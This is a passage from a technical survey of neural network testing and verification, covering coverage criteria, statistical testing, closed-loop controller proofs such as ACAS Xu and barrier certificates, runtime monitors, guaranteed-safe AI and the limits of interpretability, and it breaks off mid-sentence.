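Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. The method works better when the tester knows which network to trust. For example, *TensorFuzz* (2018) includes a search for inputs on which a network disagrees with its own quantized copy, and any such disagreement comes from the quantization.

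### Does higher coverage find more faults?

DeepGauge added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and found that coverage rose on most of its criteria. This early result seemed to support the coverage criteria, but it doesn't show that high coverage helps to find faults, because almost any new inputs can raise coverage.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the early successes. Adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it also raises coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

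Two larger studies followed in November 2020. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks so that they also raised neuron coverage, by penalising layers in which a few neurons dominate. They generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, which classified digits and small photographs or predicted steering angles. They then measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite:

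| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs that fool the network | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

So a test suite with higher coverage was often worse. Part of the reason may be that the modified attacks tried both to raise coverage and to fool the network, and the first aim can interfere with the second. The study is therefore better evidence against maximising coverage than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

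To study whether tests can improve a network, Yan and colleagues generated tests for eight networks with four coverage-based methods and two gradient-based attacks, then retrained the networks on those tests. Higher coverage did not consistently make the networks more accurate on adversarial examples. The coverage-based methods usually made larger and more visible changes to the images. Retraining on their images protected a network against the same method but not against the gradient-based attack PGD. The reverse was also true, so neither kind of test could replace the other.

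The two studies disagree about how well coverage works even for ordinary programs. Yan and colleagues treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects. If they are right, neuron coverage is based on a method that was already doubtful.

Researchers have continued to propose new criteria, such as NLC (2023), which measures how much the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion: adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and there should be a maximum so that testers know when to stop.

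In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, giving a variance of 100. Two more tests that produce 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although the tester has now tried more inputs. NLC avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42 per cent. The last layer also contributed over 89 per cent of the score on every network they tested, so the other layers had little effect on it.

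Kim and colleagues recommend judging test criteria by a wider range of faults than adversarial examples. One way is mutation testing, in which researchers create faulty versions of a network, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. In one experiment with 101 mutants, the original test images detected 44 and a set of slightly altered images detected 46. The designers of NLC had assumed that such a set must be weaker than the original because the original network still labels every altered image as before. The difference is small, but it shows that this assumption doesn't always hold.

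In the newest large study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions. One contained small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other contained similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Comparing the two separates the effect of errors from the effect of adding new texts, which the DeepGauge experiments did not do.

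The errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 per cent more than the harmless changes did. In BERT and similar models, for example, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and errors raised it by 19.8. In some cases simple neuron coverage could not rise, because the original texts had already activated every neuron.

The criteria were better at recognising repetitive tests. On classification tasks, coverage ranked varied texts above slightly altered copies of a few texts in 26 of 33 comparisons. Kim and colleagues dispute this way of judging a criterion because which of two sets is more varied depends on how variety is measured. They show that, by one published measure, 40 well-chosen images can represent the variety of 10,000.

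Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Their program made random changes to texts and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. Each version of the search produced 10,000 texts:

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

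Using all three criteria found 29 per cent more failures than random changes did, but took more computing time for the same number of texts. This is a better result than Harel-Canada and colleagues got, probably because they started from a gradient attack, which already selects changes likely to fool a network. Random changes have no such guidance, so even a weak signal helps.

Coverage can therefore help testers find new tests and spot repetitive ones, but none of these studies supports a rule that testing is finished when coverage reaches 90 or 100 per cent.

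### Covering the situations of use

Testers can also measure how well their tests cover the situations in which the system will operate, which doesn't require looking inside the network. For a self-driving car, they might list conditions such as the weather, the type of landscape and whether pedestrians are partly hidden. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with three possible values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

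In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a more manageable criterion, which Huang and colleagues call quantitative projection coverage. It requires tests to cover every combination of values for any k conditions, rather than for all conditions together. With k = 2, the tests must include rain with hidden pedestrians and rain with a mountain road, but not necessarily all three together. For the ten conditions above, this leaves 405 pairs of values, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The criterion can require more than one test for important combinations, and an optimisation program can identify which tests are missing.

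A description such as "rain with hidden pedestrians" still has to become a runnable test. Zhang and Li describe work by O'Kelly and colleagues, who created a formal language for driving scenarios and connected it to a tool that generates and runs tests automatically.

The main weakness of scenario coverage is that it depends on the list of conditions. If nobody lists low sun on a wet road, the tests can reach 100 per cent coverage without including it. Zhang and Li also warn that generated tests may not closely reflect real driving.

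Situations on the list can also be too broad. Suppose someone testing N divides the box into four bands of x2, each 0.3 wide. The lowest band runs from −0.1 to 0.2 and contains all the failing inputs. A test at the middle of that band, x2 = 0.05, still passes, because only a third of its inputs fail.

Smaller bands help, and if they are small enough compared with how fast the output can change, one test per region can amount to a proof for the whole region. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten bands per input give 100,000 regions for the five measurements of ACAS Xu and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image with 784 pixels.

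### Counting tests without a failure

Statistical testing estimates how often a network fails instead of trying to cover everything. The tester draws inputs at random from the conditions of real use and counts the failures. If the network fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For N, inputs with x2 at or below zero make up a twelfth of the box. If each test is a random point in the box, the chance that 35 tests find the fault is 1 − (11/12)³⁵, or about 95 per cent, whereas one test was enough for full neuron coverage.

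The same formula gives the number of tests needed to support a claim. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its network fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a long run without failures would be unlikely. The manufacturer needs enough tests to make that chance at most 5 per cent:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 29,956, so about 30,000 tests without a failure support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate. If one test fails, the manufacturer needs about 47,400 tests in total to support the same claim.

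This calculation doesn't depend on the size or design of the network, but it does rely on several assumptions:

- **The tests resemble real use.** If 30,000 tests took place in dry weather, they provide little evidence about snow.
- **The tests are independent.** A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring images are nearly identical and don't count as separate tests.
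- **The tester notices every failure.** If the checking method misses half of them, 30,000 apparent passes only support a rate below 1 in 5,000.
- **Nothing changes.** After retraining, the network may fail on different inputs, so the count has to start again.

A low average failure rate can also hide frequent failures in a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose one journey in 1,000 includes a child running into the road. A random sample of 30,000 journeys contains about 30 of these. If the car handles them all correctly, the tester can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it fails in fewer than about 10 per cent of such cases. Testing that situation separately 1,000 times without a failure would lower the limit to 0.3 per cent. Statistical testing therefore works better when combined with a list of important scenarios.

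Testing alone cannot practically show that a network's failure rate is very low. To show that a network meets the limit mentioned in the previous section for a chip in a car, 10 failures per billion hours, its makers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would still need 34 years, and nobody could update the network during that time. Simulation is faster, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator. A claim of such a low rate therefore needs other support, such as a proof or a simpler safety mechanism that can override the network.

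## How can a controller that contains a neural network be shown to be safe?

Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft and cars require, so researchers have also tried to prove that systems controlled by a neural network are safe. In a learning-enabled controller, a trained network computes some or all of the decisions. The controller works in a closed loop, in which it reads the state of a physical system and issues a command, the command changes the state, and the new state becomes the next input.

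A proof about the network alone can't establish that such a loop is safe. Suppose the two-neuron network N keeps a vehicle in its lane. If x1 stays at 0, then N(0, x2) = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which equals x2. Let s be the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane, with negative numbers for the left side, and let the lane end at −1 and 1. The controller issues the command u = −N(0, s) = −s, and one step later the vehicle is at:

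next s = s + g·u = (1 − g)·s

The number g measures how strongly the vehicle responds to a command. If g is 0.5, the distance halves at every step and the vehicle settles in the centre. If g is 2.5, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5. A vehicle that starts at 0.1 overshoots to −0.15, then to 0.225, and is out of the lane after six steps.

Both vehicles use the same network. A verifier can prove that, anywhere in the lane, the network's command points towards the centre and never exceeds 1 in size. The second vehicle follows these commands and still leaves the road.

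### Reachable sets

The most direct way to analyse a loop is to compute its reachable set, which contains all the states that can occur from a given set of starting points. A tool repeats three steps:

1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the current set, with the same methods as in robustness proofs.
2. Compute where those commands can take the physical system before the next command.
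3. Check that the result contains no unsafe state, and use it as the current set for the next round.

Tools can rarely compute the set of reachable states exactly, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set is safe, so is the real one. But each round starts from the previous round's larger set, so the overestimates accumulate.

Suppose g is 0.5 and the vehicle starts somewhere between 0.8 and 1. The command is then between −1 and −0.8, which changes the position by −0.5 to −0.4. Interval arithmetic adds this range to the starting range and gives a next position between 0.3 and 0.6, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.5.

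| Step | True range of s | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.0125 to 0.0156 | −1.125 to 1.153 |

The true range halves at each step, but the computed range gets 50 per cent wider. After six steps the computed range extends beyond the lane, so the proof fails even though the vehicle is almost exactly in the centre. The bounds on the network's output are exact in every row, so the whole error comes from ignoring that the command depends on the same s that it changes.

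Better tools track this dependence, for example by writing each later state as a formula in the starting state. This would remove the error here, but some error usually remains when the network or the physics is more complicated. Tools can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Reachable sets normally cover only a limited time, but they cover all future time if a later set lies inside an earlier one. With g = 0.5, a vehicle that starts anywhere in the lane is between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later. It is still in the lane, so the same argument applies to every later step and the vehicle can never leave.

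### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate uses this argument directly. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(next s) ≤ 0

B starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a system that moves continuously instead of in steps, B must be falling wherever it equals zero.

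Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.9 of the centre, and let B(s) = s² − 1. The first two conditions hold. The last condition depends on B(next s), which equals (1 − g)²·s² − 1. If g is 0.5, this is at most −0.75 whenever B(s) ≤ 0, so the vehicle always stays safe. If g is 2.5, the state 0.9 leads to −1.35, where B is about 0.82, so the condition fails.

The proof examines only one step but covers unlimited time, so no error can accumulate. The last condition also has the P and Q form that ordinary network verifiers accept. P is B(s) ≤ 0, Q is B(next s) ≤ 0, and the network is the controller, the physics and B combined into one large network.

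Finding B is the hard part. For simple systems, engineers can try polynomials. For learned controllers, researchers often train a second network to serve as B and then try to verify it. If the check fails, a different function may still work.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate doesn't show that the system gets where it should. With g = 2, a vehicle at 0.9 moves to −0.9 and back again forever. It never leaves the lane, and s² − 1 is a valid barrier certificate, but the vehicle never settles. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target, in this case the centre of the lane:

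- V(0) = 0
- V(s) > 0 for every other state
- V(next s) < V(s) for every other state

V is like energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. For V(s) = s², each step multiplies V by (1 − g)², so the conditions hold when g is strictly between 0 and 2.

In most real systems, the conditions hold only in a region around the target. Engineers look for a level c such that every state with V(s) ≤ c lies inside that region. A system that starts in this smaller set can't leave it, because V never rises. If the set is bounded and the functions are continuous, the system also converges to the target.

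Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks for both kinds of certificate in the 2026 network verification competition. The Lyapunov benchmark concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its designers trained a controller and a Lyapunov function, and replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that imitates them. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of them. Each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states between two levels of V, so the 68 proofs together don't cover the whole region. The proofs also apply to the network that imitates the drone's motion, and someone would have to bound that network's error before they applied to a real drone.

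The other benchmark, cersyve, uses common control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools must prove that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraints and that the system can't leave the accepted states. The proof must cover an entire bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks cover only small regions around chosen inputs. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples, so half of these trained certificates were wrong. This is a good reason to verify a certificate instead of trusting the training.

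### ACAS Xu from the network to the encounter

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how much a proof about a network can leave out. Its designers calculated which advisory to give in each situation and stored the results in a very large table. They then trained 45 networks to imitate the table in about one-thousandth of the space. Each network has the five inputs described in the first section. The system chooses a network according to the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second to either side, and strong turns of 3 degrees per second.

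The ten standard properties concern only the networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. Of the resulting 186 problems, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample.

Even a network that met all ten properties could cause a collision. The property about an intruder straight ahead, for example, doesn't guarantee that the aircraft turns early enough, or that the next advisory won't undo the turn.

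*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the whole encounter under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

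They made the problem manageable by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then receives only a limited number of different inputs, so a tool can run it on each one and doesn't need to calculate bounds. They also worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the possible near-collisions into small sets. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
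3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every set, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a starting state, the tool replays that encounter without rounding. If the replay has no near-collision, the tool makes the grid finer and tries again.

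The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replays too. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, a faster aircraft was coming from behind, and the slower one was already moving out of its path. The system turned the slower aircraft back into the path, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

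Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They proved that the rounded system was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. They also found a case between 950 and 1,000 feet per second in which the original networks allowed a near-collision.

The proof has two gaps. It applies only to the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to install the rounding as well to get the guarantee. It also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

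Random testing was much worse at finding these failures. In encounters at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 17 near-collisions. When the altitude difference was shrinking, they occurred about once in 21 million simulations. Across 300 million simulations, random testing found no failures with the aircraft flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

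The result shows that researchers can almost solve a benchmark while the system it came from still steers aircraft into each other. The networks come from an early prototype, so the result isn't evidence that any aircraft in service is unsafe.

### What current tools can prove

The best overview of closed-loop tools is the yearly comparison by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools tried 12 benchmarks, and the organisers deliberately did not rank them. These are some of the results for three of the tools:

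| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Only for a smaller starting set |
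| Cart balances a pole | Only for a smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft approaches another safely | No proof | No proof | Only for a smaller starting set |

None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons, and the difficulty comes mostly from the control loop. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has 500 steps in which errors can accumulate. CORA's proof covers only 40 per cent of the starting range for each of the four state variables, or about 2.6 per cent of the starting set's volume. For the drone, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after it reduced each of the six uncertain starting ranges to a hundredth of its size.

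No tool solved the full spacecraft problem, although the simulations showed no apparent problems. The reachable set that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance between the spacecraft.

The two robot controllers have the same task and the same number of neurons, but training one of them to tolerate uncertain inputs reduced CORA's running time from almost seven minutes to about two seconds. Engineers who need a proof may therefore do better to train a different network than to wait for a better tool. The tools that returned from 2025 settled almost exactly the same problems as before, though JuliaReach got faster.

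Whether a controller is found to be safe also depends on how the control loop is modeled. The benchmarks specify that the network updates its command at fixed intervals, but the tool immrax models the updates as continuous. For a pendulum with the same network and physics, immrax found a violation of the property that the other three tools proved. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot can choose how hard to follow an advisory. For one initial climb rate, the encounter is safe if the pilot always picks the middle option and unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst.

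*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of NNV, a tool that has long supported closed loops whose physical models can be linear or nonlinear and can switch between modes. But none of the paper's new experiments involves a closed loop, and the tool can't handle the attention mechanism in transformers.

NNV3 also includes conformal prediction, the statistical method for large networks. In one experiment on an object detector, the outputs fall within the computed set for at least 99.9 per cent of inputs, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The guarantee would be weaker in a control loop, where even a 99.9 per cent probability of staying within bounds at each step would guarantee only about 90 per cent over 100 steps. The method also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, but a controller's own commands affect which inputs it gets next.

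### Controllers that use a camera

All these methods need a formula that turns the state of the system into the network's input. For ACAS Xu, the formula is simple geometry. If the input is a camera image, the formula would have to calculate every pixel from the vehicle's position, and nobody has such a formula for a real scene.

In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They replaced the camera with a generative network trained to produce such images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and a few extra numbers that account for other variation in the scene. Connecting the generator's output directly to the controller forms a single network with only a few inputs, so existing tools can analyse the control loop. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards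 the centre for every image the generator can produce.

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark based on this network. Two of its four inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two describe the surroundings. The tools had to check whether, in each small region, the combined network stays close to a simple linear formula that a closed-loop analysis can use in place of the network. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

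So the mathematics is manageable, and the main doubt, as with simulators, is whether the generated images match real ones. Katz and colleagues measured how many real images their generator could approximately reproduce, but this only tests a sample of images and does not prove that they all match.

Generators can also get the scene wrong. Another competition benchmark uses a generator that draws a car at a requested distance and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the two distances stay close in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. In each counterexample, either the generator drew the car at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it, and the benchmark can't show which. Either way, a safety proof that relied on these pictures would be doubtful.

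### Monitors and backup controllers

When engineers can't prove useful properties of the network, they can build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the network. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that is not assumed to be safe, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

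Let R be a set of safe states from which the backup can keep the system inside R forever. At every step, the monitor predicts where the network's command would lead. If the next state is certain to be in R, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. By the same reasoning as for a barrier certificate, the system never leaves R, whatever the network does.

This works even for the vehicle with g = 2.5. The backup can be the command u = −0.4·s, which returns the vehicle to the centre in one step, so R is the whole lane. If the vehicle starts at 0.1, the monitor accepts the network's first five commands and the vehicle swings out to −0.76. The sixth command would take the vehicle to 1.14, so the monitor rejects it and the backup returns the vehicle to the centre.

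The guarantee does not cover how well the system works. If a gust of wind pushed this vehicle off the centre again, the swings would start over. A cautious monitor may also override the network so often that the network is of little use.

Some systems also lack a good backup. A car, for example, has no manoeuvre that is safe everywhere, since stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. F-16 fighters do have one. Since 2014 they have had a similar safeguard, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the computer rolls it upright and pulls up.

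The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the system's state. If it gets this from the same neural network that processes camera images for the controller, an error in that network can make both fail. A detector for unusual images may help, but there is usually no proof that it works.

Finally, the monitor and the backup depend on the model of the vehicle. Suppose engineers believe that g is 0.5 when it is really 2.5. At −0.76, their monitor predicts that the network's command will take the vehicle to −0.38, so it allows the command, and the vehicle ends up outside the lane. The backup does even worse, because its command of −2·s, which would be right for g = 0.5, multiplies the vehicle's offset from the centre by −4 with the true g.

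### The environment model and "guaranteed safe" AI

Each of these proofs shows that a system is safe if the environment behaves as the model says. The proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI would extend such proofs from controllers to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
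- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

These correspond closely to the environment, the property and the verification procedure from the first section, but the proposal is more ambitious. It is meant for AI systems much more capable and general than a steering controller, and its supporters expect AI to help write the world models and find the proofs.

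Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world. For the threats people worry about most, such as an AI system that helps create a disease, a useful model would have to describe human biology in detail. Dickson argues that nobody is close to building such a model or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use it. Writing the specification is also a problem. If nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, it's hard to see how anyone could define harm to a person in terms of everything an AI system might do.

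Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can use ranges and probabilities and allow for anything its builders can't rule out. Supporters would also start with narrow uses, such as running a particular machine, where good models already exist. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if the two differ. The alternative is usually testing, which also depends on assumptions about the world, though these often go unstated.

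The first reply is correct, but a looser model can make the proof impossible. Bak and Tran point out that ACAS Xu can clearly be unsafe if the intruder is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision. If the world model allows such an intruder, no controller can be proved safe, so the modeller has to exclude some behaviour and hope that it doesn't occur. The monitor is also limited, because it can detect a mistake in the model only after the world has departed from the model, which may be too late for the backup.

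Verification is easier to defend as a way of finding faults than as a way of proving safety. ACAS Xu failed in a model with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flew straight. Such encounters can happen, so the failures matter even though the model is unrealistic. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have given little reassurance, because real sensors are noisy and real intruders turn.

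The verifier seems to be the least of the three problems. Vibecheck, a tool written by an AI, settled every Lyapunov and certificate problem in the 2026 competition. But more computing power can't show that the world model is right. For the vehicle in its lane, s² − 1 is a valid barrier certificate for every g from 0 to 2, even if g changes at each step, so the proof doesn't need the exact value of g. But worn tyres or a heavy load may change how the vehicle responds, so someone still has to measure whether g stays in that range.

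## Can interpretability help to verify a network?

None of the proofs described so far require anyone to understand the network. A verifier computes its answer from the weights, and the backup controllers in the previous section work even if nobody knows why the network behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to understand networks, but it isn't obvious how much that understanding helps with safety.

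Zhang and Li call interpretability "undoubtedly a crucial need" in safety-critical applications, and they want explanations that let people predict how a system will behave, including when something has gone wrong. They therefore don't consider explanations of single predictions or visualisations of internal layers meaningful for safety assurance, although most of the interpretability papers they reviewed are about these. Knowing why a car braked at one junction doesn't tell an engineer what it will do at the next. Zhang and Li see more promise in methods that describe a network's internal logic, for example as a decision tree, but they found few of these, and most worked only on small image networks or specific kinds of model.

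They also point out that anyone who has an explanation still has to confirm that it is correct. Proofs can help with this.

### Ways to explain a network

Local explanations concern a single decision. The simplest ones use the gradient of the network's output. Near (1, 0.5), the output of the two-neuron network N is 2·x2, so the gradient is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. This suggests that only x2 matters.

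A method called LIME makes many random changes to the input, runs the network on each version, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the changes to (1, 0.5) are small, LIME also finds 2·x2.

SHAP, which combines six earlier methods in one framework, divides the output among the inputs. A simple version replaces all the inputs with baseline values, restores them one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. If the baseline for N is (0, 0), restoring x1 and then x2 adds 0 and then 1 to the output, while restoring x2 and then x1 adds 0.5 each time. So x1 gets 0.25 and x2 gets 0.75. If the baseline is (0.5, 0) instead, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1.

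Global surrogates are simple models that approximate the whole network, such as a decision tree trained on the network's outputs. The rule "accept if x2 is positive" is a perfect surrogate for N on all inputs within 0.6 of (1, 0.5).

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour, and try to work out what it computes.

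### Explanations that look right and are wrong

Most of these explanations of N become inaccurate further from the reference input. At (−1, 0.5), both neurons output 0 and N rejects. Changing x1 alone has therefore reversed the decision, although the gradient gave x1 no importance. The surrogate rule still accepts this input. Zhang and Li make a similar criticism of LIME, which assumes that the boundary between labels is straight near the input, although in most complex networks it isn't. The SHAP values also depend on the choice of baseline.

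Many explanations of language models have a further weakness because they describe a substitute for the model. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate a layer using a short list of active features. The two main types of substitute are sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the layer's values, and transcoders, which reproduce its calculation. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

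In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested substitutes of both types on five families of language models. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence were about growing a pathogen, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have blocked the request. After a minor rewording that kept the meaning, the strongest features were about workplace culture.

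They also compared the 20 strongest features before and after such changes, using a score that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could lower the average score across layers to 0.37, meaning about 11 of the 20 features stayed among the strongest. Having a language model rephrase the sentence lowered it to 0.13. For Gemma 2, another language model, the scores were 0.78 and 0.54.

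Some of the changes in features may accurately reflect instability in the underlying model rather than a flaw in the substitute, because the model changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. To separate the two problems, Ladner and Althoff used verification tools to bound how far the substitute's values can differ from the model's when the wording changes. They found a substantial gap in every layer of GPT-2, and it was larger in later layers. Loose bounds do not fully explain the increase, because the differences found by their attacks also grew.

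Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the proved limit on the gap by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive a change in wording. Each result also covers only one layer, and Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine the results into a proof about a whole language model.

They also cite two recent findings that cast doubt on feature labels. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

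*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that there is still a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees. It gives several reasons, including the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. Because of this effect, an experiment that removes a component can make it look less important than it is.

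### Sufficient reasons

One kind of explanation comes with a guarantee from the start. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that guarantees the decision as long as those features keep their values, whatever the other features do within a stated range. For an input x, a distance e and a set of features S, the condition is:

For every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ e that agrees with x on all features in S: the network gives z and x the same label

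For N at the input (1, 0.5) with e = 0.6, x1 ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and x2 from −0.1 to 1.1. If x2 stays at 0.5, the output is at least 0.9 for every x1 in its range, so N always accepts and x2 alone is a sufficient reason. If x1 stays at 1 and x2 varies, N rejects (1, −0.1), so x1 alone is not a sufficient reason.

Each of these checks is an ordinary verification query in which P fixes some inputs and lets the others vary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a common search method that starts with every feature in the set and tries to remove each one in turn. The method leaves a feature out if the verifier can prove that the remaining features are sufficient. If the verifier runs out of time, the feature stays, so a slow verifier leads to longer explanations.

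The result can depend on the order in which the method tries to remove features. N rejects (−1, −0.1). If e is 0.6 again, fixing x1 at −1 guarantees rejection, and so does fixing x2 at −0.1, but N accepts some inputs when both vary. Either feature alone is therefore a sufficient reason, and the method returns whichever it tries to remove last. Someone who sees only that reason may wrongly conclude that the other feature didn't matter.

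In larger networks, removing features in different orders can also give reasons of very different lengths. Removing them one at a time takes one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit. Finding the shortest reason takes exponentially many queries in the worst case, and each query is NP-hard.

The problem is easier for neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. A verifier can calculate separately how far each feature could lower the score. Suppose the score is 1 above the threshold for acceptance, and three features could lower it by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The first two together can lower it by at most 0.8, so the third feature alone is a sufficient reason for acceptance. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find the shortest reason without an exponential number of queries.

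However, these models can't represent interactions between features, such as when a drug dose is safe for adults but not for children. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that even interactions among a small, fixed number of features make the problem as hard as for general networks.

They offer two ways around this. One is to restrict the model so that its features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other. In tests on nine datasets, they compared this method with removing features one at a time in a fixed order. Four of the results show the range:

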